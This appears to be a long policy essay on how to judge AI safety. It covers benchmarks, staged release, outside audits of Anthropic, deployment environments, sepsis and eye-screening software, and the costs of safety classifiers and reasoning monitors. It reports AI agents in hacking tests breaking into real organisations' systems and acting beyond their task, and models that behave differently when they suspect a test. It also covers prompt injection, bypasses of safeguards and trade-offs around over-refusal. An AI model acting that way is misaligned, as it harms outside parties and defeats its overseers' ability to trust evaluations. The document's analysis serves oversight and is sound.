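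The EU AI Act created an exception in Article 10, which lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, must not pass it on, and must delete it once the bias is corrected. The exception did not cover employers who buy a hiring program and want to check it, or developers of systems outside the high-risk category.

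In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act to extend the permission to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that deploy them. During negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping the strict necessity test. They adopted the amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, in May 2026.

The regulation also delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Those for listed areas such as hiring will now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. One reason, according to the European Parliament research briefing *AI Act*, was that the technical standards were late. The law presumes that a company following these standards complies with the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October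 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the rest are published, a company that measures a disparity in its hiring program has no agreed way to tell whether it has done enough about it.

### Whether a test result carries over

These calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that nobody can justify that assumption for deep learning, the method behind recent advances in AI.

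Their argument starts from crash tests. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h, because the forces are smaller under Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration). Drug trials also rely on theory. Researchers know that body weight affects how a drug works, so they include patients of different weights and can apply the results to future patients. In both cases, the regulator can use a causal theory to choose tests and judge how far the results extend.

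A deep learning model has no such theory behind it. During training it picks up any pattern that helps, including accidental ones. Stanovsky and colleagues cite a model that tended to answer "yes" to any question containing the words "Do you see a", and another that identified every sports picture as tennis. They also imagine a regulator testing a talking toy on a list of safe and dangerous requests. If every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help", the toy can pass by refusing requests with that word, and then give bomb-making instructions to a child who asks without using it. They conclude that no benchmark, however large, can show how a model will behave in future.

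They find two technical remedies inadequate. Mathematical verification would prove that a model behaves properly on every possible input, but even simple properties are intractable to verify in a large model. Distilling the model into a smaller one reduces performance, and the result is still too complex to understand. Collecting more realistic test questions doesn't solve the problem either, because developers adjust their models until they pass, which fits the models to the test.

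Their conclusion is too strong. The 3/*n* rule works without a causal theory, as long as the test cases are drawn at random from the conditions of use. A regulator who sampled real conversations with the toy could estimate its failure rate without understanding the model. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Crash tests also predict how cars will do in other kinds of crash less well than the example suggests. In 2012 a US insurers' institute began crashing cars so that only a quarter of the front hit the barrier, and many models that had done well in earlier tests did badly.

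Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that drugs and cars still cause unforeseen harm, but say that scientists can then correct their theory, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. This is a real disadvantage, and it matters most when random sampling isn't possible. Before release, there are no real conversations to sample. After release, some users will attack the system by searching for requests that the testers never tried, and those requests are not a random sample.

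Stanovsky and colleagues distrust all benchmarks, so they would regulate AI systems according to how they are used. A person would have to oversee every decision in high-risk areas such as medical devices and border control, however well the model performed in tests. Low-risk products such as games would carry warnings like those on cigarettes. This approach avoids having to prove that a model is safe, but the regulator would need evidence that the human overseers catch its mistakes. Stanovsky and colleagues themselves worry that overseers may approve whatever the model suggests.

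### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can also gather the missing evidence during use, provided that it starts small. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes, with regular reviews and safety requirements that change as evidence accumulates. The arithmetic supports them. After *n* uses without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. If the next stage consists of *m* uses, the expected number of failures in it is therefore at most about

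3 × *m*/*n*.

A developer whose system has had 1,000 uses without a failure should expect no more than about three failures in the next 1,000, but going straight to a million uses risks 3,000. By doubling the total each time, the developer can get from a thousand uses to a million in ten steps without taking a large risk at any step.

This approach is the best answer to Stanovsky and colleagues for taxis, hiring programs and most chatbots. It samples real use, so nobody has to predict it. But it works only if the developer notices failures and can withdraw or repair the system, which rules out open-weight models. It also assumes that society can tolerate a few failures. Three minor collisions may be acceptable if they reveal that a car needs work, but three successful attacks with biological weapons would not be. For harms on that scale, people have to judge the risk from indirect evidence,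 such as tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

### What outside evaluators can see

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such a judgement. Part of it covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, that would undermine any conclusion the company drew from its good behaviour.

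METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

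That review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could not inspect the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it removed nothing.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. It announced on October 15, 2026 that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, and would get company computers and a place to work. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish but can still require them to remove confidential information. Its other outside evaluators have less access.

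On November 5, METR published two assessments of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, both based on extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, which would matter to a regulator even if the immediate risk was low.

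METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of the new arrangement. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and no outside expert can now check METR's reading.

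Redactions on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, identifies everything important to its conclusions that the companies removed. But research speed is among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so the company has good commercial reasons to hide evidence about it. A government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could examine such evidence without publishing it, and the European Commission already has the power to evaluate models itself. The public would still have to trust the inspector's judgement, as it now has to trust METR's.

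### How complete incident records are

Staged release and outside review both depend on someone recording what goes wrong. If people report only a share *s* of failures, then *n* uses without a report show only that the failure rate is below about

3/(*s* × *n*).

When one failure in ten reaches the record, a regulator needs ten times as many uses to reach the same conclusion.

Driverless car crashes are unusually well recorded, because the cars' sensors detect collisions and US law requires operators to report them. Nothing similar exists for most AI systems. An applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects usually receives the same letter as every other rejected applicant, and so has no reason to suspect a mistake. California's requirement to report AI incidents covers only frontier developers and critical incidents. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on the press, so they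 mostly contain cases that journalists heard about. They also seldom record how often people used a system without trouble, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

Even a developer with complete logs can overlook an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to quickly search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access, and disclosed three of the four incidents in July 2026.

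The search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic had kept a full record of the January break-in but found it only about seven months later, after a request from an outside evaluator.

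## Deployment environments and the risk of the whole system

In the hacking tests of Claude models that led to break-ins, the harm came from the weights together with their deployment environment. The break-ins were possible only because of a mistake in the network settings. If the connection had been closed, the same commands from the same models would have reached only simulated machines. Anthropic adds that the models ran without the safeguards in its released products, as is usual in such tests.

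Some arithmetic shows how much the environment can matter. If a system makes *n* decisions with an error rate *e*, and people catch a share *c* of the errors before they take effect, the number that get through is

*n* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

A program with a 2% error rate makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. If reviewers catch 90% of them, 20 remain. A program with half the error rate but no reviewers leaves 100 errors uncaught, so a buyer who compared only the error rates would choose the system with more uncaught errors. The error rate also varies with the cases the program handles.

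### The parts of an environment

Users are the most obvious part of a deployment environment. The same answer about the lethal dose of a painkiller helps a pharmacist but endangers someone who is suicidal.

Inputs matter because a model may take instructions from whatever it reads. An assistant that sees only its owner's notes is fairly safe from outsiders, but if it also reads incoming email, a stranger can hide a command in a message. This attack is known as prompt injection.

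An AI agent's tools and permissions determine how much harm its mistakes can do. An agent that can send payments, rather than only draft them, could empty its owner's account. Tools also make a model more capable. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, a product that connects a Claude model to external tools and databases. This makes the model much better at programming without adding to its training compute.

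AISI gave agents permission to use the internet during a hacking evaluation because a real attacker would have access to it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond what the task required and acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI responded by changing the test environment rather than the models. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

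Hardware includes the cameras and sensors that supply a model's inputs, as well as the chips it runs on. A clinic with a poor internet connection may lose access to a remote model during working hours, or have to run a smaller one on its own computer.

How well human oversight works depends on how much the overseers have to check. A nurse who gets one alarm a day will probably look into it, but if she gets fifty and most are false, she may stop checking them.

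### Can a model be safe on its own?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote the best-known argument that it usually can't. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay from their newsletter in March 2024, deals mainly with deliberate misuse. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Whether a model's output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it.
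2. The model often can't know what that will be, because a person with bad intentions can leave it out of the request.
3. A model that can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one must grant both or refuse both.
4. Refusing both would usually block too much legitimate work.
5. Defences against misuse therefore belong mainly outside the model.

Phishing emails illustrate the argument well. A phishing email tries to get the recipient to open a dangerous link or attachment, but its text may be identical to an honest colleague's email about an urgent deadline. The danger is in the linked page, which the model never sees. To avoid helping with phishing however the request was worded, a model would have to stop writing emails altogether. An email scanner can check the link, so the defence belongs there.

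The fourth premise is about what is lost when developers block legitimate outputs, as the essay's own correction shows. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule. They withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the subject consented. Many developers nevertheless block all nudes because they accept losing the legitimate ones. The essay keeps two exceptions, sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text, where the output is a problem however it is used.

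Suppose that a share *q* of requests that look alike are malicious, that granting a malicious one does harm *H* on average, and that refusing an honest one loses a benefit *B*. Refusing them all is better when

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B*.

If one request in 1,000 is malicious, refusing them all is justified only if the harm from a malicious request is more than 999 times the benefit of a legitimate one. Few people would say that of help with emails, since most phishing attempts fail and most emails are useful. With detailed help for making a pathogen, the share of malicious requests may be far smaller, but the harm could be thousands of lives. Refusal may therefore be right even when a model cannot determine a user's intentions.

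Dangerous technical knowledge is a harder case for the essay. It argues that information about pathogens is already on the internet and the real obstacles are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Questions about those steps look like ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping someone make or spread a pathogen.

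That view was reasonable in 2024, when the models were much weaker, but it fits Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 less well, given Anthropic's judgement of how much they could help someone make a weapon. Knowledge of how to make weapons goes wherever the model's weights go, whereas a phishing email becomes dangerous only when someone adds a malicious link. A developer can filter out this knowledge before release, but O'Brien and colleagues found that a user can restore part of it by giving the model the right passage.

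*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe's reply to the essay, therefore seems closer to the truth. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say they don't regard safety training as useless. They are right that it can't be the main defence against phishing, but they underrate it for weapons.

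### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Their essay is about misuse, but hospital software provides better numbers on how an environment affects a model. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Sepsis can kill quickly, so early warning is valuable, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

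The usual measure of accuracy for such a model is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan team tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and got 0.63. At the alert level the team examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but still missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. About one alert in eight was right.

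The gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's comes partly from how each tested the model, not only from the move to a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, team member Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. A model tested this way can get credit for detecting sepsis that a doctor has already noticed. The Michigan team used a stricter definition of sepsis and excluded scores that came after treatment had begun.

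A comparison of nine hospitals in one network is better evidence about the environment because a single study covered them all. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the results, which range from 0.54 to 0.72. The two worst results came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of admissions. Pooling three studies with more than 920,000 admissions gives 0.65, well below Epic's range.

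Epic released a second version in 2022, which a hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It beat the original everywhere. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

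| Health system | Accuracy measure | Patients with sepsis | Score that triggers an alert | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

A hospital can't simply copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Part of the spread between sites may come from local adjustment, since each site ran a slightly different model.

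The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alerts were right in Oregon. The reason is the number of sick patients. Let *r* be the share of patients with sepsis, *s* the share of them who trigger an alert, and *a* the share of the other patients who trigger one. The share of alerts that are right is then

*s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + *a* × (1 − *r*)).

At MetroHealth, *s* was 60% and *a* was about 4%, which gives roughly the figure in the table. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, the alarm would have been right about half the time with the same *s* and *a*. A regulator who approved the model on its accuracy measure alone would not know how many false alarms the nurses would get.

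The new model's performance also depends on how quickly the laboratory returns results. It is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to leave out patients who developed sepsis before one was available, who made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The study also couldn't show whether the alerts saved lives, and doctors' responses to them may have made the model look more accurate than it was. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

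### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and cause blindness. Thailand has about 1,500 eye doctors, half of them in Bangkok, for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. This shortage makes software that reads photographs of the retina attractive. By the time Google took its system to Thai clinics, such programs had detected more than 90% of diseased eyes and correctly cleared more than 90% of healthy ones.

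Google's system, used in 11 clinics starting in 2018, rejected about a fifth of the eye photographs as too poor to grade. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken, and slow internet connections made patients wait longer. A patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy. Rejecting a poor photograph is better than guessing, but the earlier accuracy figures didn't show how many patients the clinics would have to send away.

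*Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, a later review, says that the image problems halted the study, but the work continued. *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning* draws on 3,507 participants in a prospective study of Google's software at Thai hospitals, some of whom were screened as late as January 2020. In the main results of that prospective study, published in 2022, the system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, against 85% for the retina specialists who graded the same patients. In *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, other researchers studied cameras from Thailand's national screening programme that ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels.

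Poor early results in the field do not prove that a model is unfit for use. Rules for such software could require a trial where it will be used, with the local cameras and staff, and a report on how many cases the system gives no result for.

### Driverless cars and their permitted conditions

Road regulators already limit their approval of driverless cars to particular environments. A car's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and weather for which the company designs it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, treat this as typical of traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use.

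California requires a company that applies for a driverless permit to state the conditions in which its cars are designed to drive themselves, and to certify that they cannot do so outside those conditions. Approval can be narrow. In 2023, for example, the state let Mercedes-Benz offer a system that drives on certain motorways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour. A company can get permission for what it has shown to work and apply for more later, which suits releasing a system in stages.

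Limits on where driverless cars may operate exclude known difficulties, but they can't list everything that turns up on a permitted road. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars after minor crashes into gates, chains and similar barriers. In December it recalled more than 3,000 because they could drive past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further cases even after Waymo updated its software, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation there. The federal road safety regulator opened another that month, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

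None of this contradicts Waymo's low injury rate. A car can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle one situation badly, and a low average injury rate is little reassurance when that situation is a stopped school bus. The recalls also show how much control the company keeps over its cars after deployment. Both were software updates, which Waymo could install on its whole fleet without bringing any cars to a garage. If an update fails, the company can take its cars off the road.

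### Who can recall a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has much the same control as Waymo. The developer can monitor requests, ban a user, improve the safeguards when someone finds a way around them, or withdraw the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think catching misuse afterwards is much easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account together instead of judging each one alone.

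Publishing the weights permanently removes these options. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that openness also has benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone, and no company can change or retire the version the hospital tested its procedures on. Some kinds of safety research also require access to the weights.

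Many people who use open-weight models rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor its customers. The *AI Snake Oil* essay suggests holding every host to the same standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, whether the model is open or closed. This would help with careless users and small-time criminals, but a determined attacker would rent bare hardware instead.

The UK government's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026, days before its planned release as open weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was well behind the leading US models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model until then. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small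 company network, which it completed in one of ten attempts.

The comparison with the US models measures ability, not risk. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to see everything the models could do. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3. A member of the public could therefore get nearly all the hacking ability that the governments measured in Kimi K3, but not all that they measured in the stronger US models.

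AISI had earlier estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, and it regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare. Open-weight models were also cheaper to run: a long attempt to hack the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

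Nobody can correct an open-weight release afterwards, so the decision has to be right in advance. AISI rates two measures as most important for open-weight models: control of the training data and pre-release audits with full access to the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release in tiers, where a developer shares a model more widely as it demonstrates safety in a given context. The proposal makes sense for every tier but the last. Vetted researchers may work in a controlled context, but once the weights are public, the developer has to account for every context, including ones that don't exist yet.

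### The test as an environment

A laboratory test also has users, inputs, permissions and oversight, which may differ from those in real use. The simulated network in Kimi K3's test had no defenders and no penalty for tripping an alarm, which made it easier to attack than a real network. But a real attacker may have a larger inference budget or better tools than the testers gave the model, so a test can overstate or understate the risk.

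Testers of recent models also have to consider what environment the model thinks it is in. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in pre-deployment tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read a model's internal processing, and a second model judged whether awareness of being tested had shaped some concrete choice. It found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company gives little idea of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a regulator could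 allow for a known effect, such as models behaving 10% better in tests, but not for one of unknown size and direction.

A model can also mistake a real system for a simulation, as the testers' instructions encouraged Claude to do in the break-ins. A model that has learned to expect tests may be least careful when a situation looks like a test but isn't. Developers want a model to behave the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, and Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published principles. An ordinary test can't establish whether a model does this, because that requires comparing the model's behavior during tests with its behavior outside them.

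### Regulating the use or the model

If risk depends heavily on the environment, perhaps the law should too. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare large pickup trucks that careful drivers take through a city at 10 miles an hour with small cars that inexperienced teenagers drive at 90. The small cars are more dangerous even though the trucks are more powerful. They point out that traffic law sets the same speed limit for both.

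One proposal is to start AI rules from a system's intended use and whether its training data suits that use. Developers would disclose which fields the data covers, where it came from, how old it is and how the model scores on measures of bias. An industry body or a government centre would then rate the model for particular uses, much as the video game industry rates games by age, and a rating could expire. Compute could still trigger closer scrutiny.

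The hospital results support the argument about context more strongly than the argument about training data. Epic's first sepsis model was trained on the same data wherever it was used, yet its accuracy varied widely among nine hospitals in one network. A rating at the point of sale might have given those hospitals reason to be cautious, but they could not have used it to predict which of them would get a useful alarm. For this reason, Patel and colleagues and the 2026 validation study both call for testing at each site.

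The comparison with cars is also incomplete, because traffic law regulates both the machine and its use. Most countries require a special licence to drive a heavy lorry, however careful the driver intends to be, and they inspect the vehicle as well as policing the road.

The main objection to rules based on use is that a general-purpose model has too many uses for a regulator to write rules for each one. People use the same chatbot for tax returns, rashes, school essays and broken code. The reply is that a regulator needs rules only for the uses where mistakes do serious damage. The EU AI Act lists such areas, including hiring, education and border control, and its high-risk duties apply there at any level of compute. The Act treats compute as a proxy for risk only in its rules for the largest general-purpose models, though Frazier and Reddie count it among the laws that take this approach.

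A list of regulated uses does not help much against hackers and others who hide what they are doing, because it relies on users to register, as a hospital would register its sepsis alarm if the law required it. Some dangers may also arise before a model has any customers, such as while its developer is using it internally. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects that many proposed AI policies fail to confront the realities of creating powerful AI safely. For dangers like these, the law has to apply to the developer or the host, and a compute threshold is one way to choose which developers to examine.

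McDermid and colleagues call this kind of work upstream safety. It deals with matters that no single application settles, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, while downstream safety deals with a system where it is used. A country needs both, and has to decide who is responsible where they meet. Under the EU Act, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, takes on a provider's duties. A small employer in that position can test the system on its own applicants, but it can't examine the training data or the weights and has to rely on the developer's documentation for those.

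## Trade-offs between safety, cost, speed and performance

Most safety measures cost money, take time or make the product less useful. For example, a developer has to pay people to write model documentation that a small employer can rely on. Companies often cite such drawbacks when they resist a rule, so it matters how large the drawbacks are and whether they are avoidable.

### The frontier

Making a model safer can take money, cause delay, lead the model to refuse honest requests or reduce its ability, as when data filtering makes it worse at neighbouring subjects. Of all the designs that present methods allow, the safest at each level of sacrifice form a frontier. Let *F*(*c*) be the greatest safety a developer can get with a sacrifice of *c* or less. *F*(*c*) never falls as *c* rises, because a developer who can sacrifice more doesn't have to.

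A developer on the frontier of these trade-offs can become safer only by giving up some money, speed or performance. Anthropic did this when it let Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards block more harmless work in exchange for a wider margin against hacking. An invention shifts the whole frontier, so that the same money buys more safety. A careless developer is inside the frontier and could become safer while giving up almost nothing. In the tests where Claude models broke into real computer systems, for example, nobody had meant to open the internet connection, and closing it would have taken almost no money or effort.

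A company's complaint that safety is too expensive is convincing only if the company could not make its system safer without raising costs or losing speed or performance. Outsiders can rarely tell whether that is the case, and the best evidence is often what a competitor, or the same company a year later, achieves for less money.

### What a filter costs

Anthropic has published detailed figures on the trade-offs of one safeguard, a classifier that blocks dangerous chatbot conversations. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to read users' questions and another to read the model's answers as it wrote them. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the protected model refused more than 95% of attempts to defeat its safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and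 raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype refused far more ordinary requests because the team had prioritized strictness.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs. The table sets the added compute of the oldest at 100:

| Design | Added compute | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary requests refused |
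|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe inside the model, then a stronger check for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Reading questions and answers together took 50% more compute and roughly halved the rate of serious weaknesses, trading compute for safety. Adding a classifier that uses little compute in front, along with newer models and more efficient software, then improved this trade-off, giving about the same protection for less than a fifth of the compute.

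Part of the saving comes from using the expensive check rarely. If the cheap check costs *a* per request, the expensive one costs *b*, and a share *e* of requests goes on to the expensive one, the average cost is

*a* + *e* × *b*.

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the stronger one and passed on about 10% of requests, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 of the compute needed to run the stronger one on every request. The rest of the saving came from newer models and software, and the updated stronger classifier alone cut compute to a third. The probe applies a simple formula to numbers the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Because the probe adds almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of requests, the average falls to about 0.055,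 roughly an eighth of 0.43. The team measured the same eightfold saving on real traffic.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newest design adds about 1% to compute, down from 23.7%, and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, down from 0.38 points. The fall in compute is well supported. The fall in refusals is less impressive than it looks, because the older design refused only 0.073% of ordinary requests in the 2026 comparison, and the newest design refuses slightly more than the one before it.

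The gain in protection is also uncertain. Testers found one weakness in 198,000 attempts on the newest design. By the rule for rare failures, the true rate could be as high as 4.7/198,000, or 0.024 per thousand, which is above the oldest design's measured rate of 0.019 per thousand. The rule also assumes that attempts are independent, but testers learn from their failures. More reassuringly, about 1,700 hours of attacks on the newest design produced no single method that worked on all the forbidden questions.

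Safety training can make a model less useful even when it doesn't refuse to answer. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared answers from models with and without safety training in several languages. Refusals explained most of the loss in usefulness on one set of questions, but on two others the models with safety training gave worse answers even where they did not refuse, and the loss differed between languages. A developer that reports only its models' refusal rate in English could miss much of this loss.

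### Paying for reasoning that a monitor can read

When a model writes out its reasoning, another model can read it for signs of deception or cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this works much better than watching only a model's actions and answers, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, probably because a large model does more internal computation per token and so can write out less of its reasoning. But the small model needed more inference compute and sometimes performed slightly worse. OpenAI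 calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax".

The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model did not fit the trend. The ability tests covered mathematics, science and programming, which resembled the training tasks, and the comparison left out how long users would have to wait. OpenAI also found a cheaper option. A company can ask the model follow-up questions about a suspicious answer and read its reasoning about those, paying for this only when it wants a closer look.

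Running the monitor also takes compute. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If every request needs 20% more compute, the same chips can serve about 17% fewer requests.

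### When longer reasoning makes a model harder to fool

Extra inference compute can also make a model more resistant to attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two of OpenAI's reasoning models tasks such as arithmetic and web browsing, and added hostile text to steer them to a wrong answer. The models had no special training against these attacks. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero.

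Giving the model more time to reason did not reliably protect it against requests for misuse. A model can tell whether it has obeyed a rule to ignore instructions in a certain passage, but even people often disagree about whether general information on a crime amounts to help with it. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, for whom more time helps in applying a clear law but not in fixing an unclear one.

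Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same pattern in 12 open-weight models. Raising one 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions it ignored from about 35% to 75%. Another model refused about 70% of harmful requests at every budget. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), longer reasoning did little for a model that interprets images until researchers made its image-processing component more robust. Extra compute seems to add to a model's existing protection but to be a poor replacement for it.

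Longer reasoning can do harm if outsiders can read it. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of revealing something the model should not disclose, the chance of at least one such token is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning budget grew. They caution that unwanted text in the reasoning is not always dangerous in practice.

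A provider that runs its own model can show the reasoning to a monitor and hide it from users, which keeps most of the benefit. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model on private hardware. A law requiring companies to show users a model's full reasoning would make the model easier to scrutinise but might also make it leak more information.

### Compression for phones and cars

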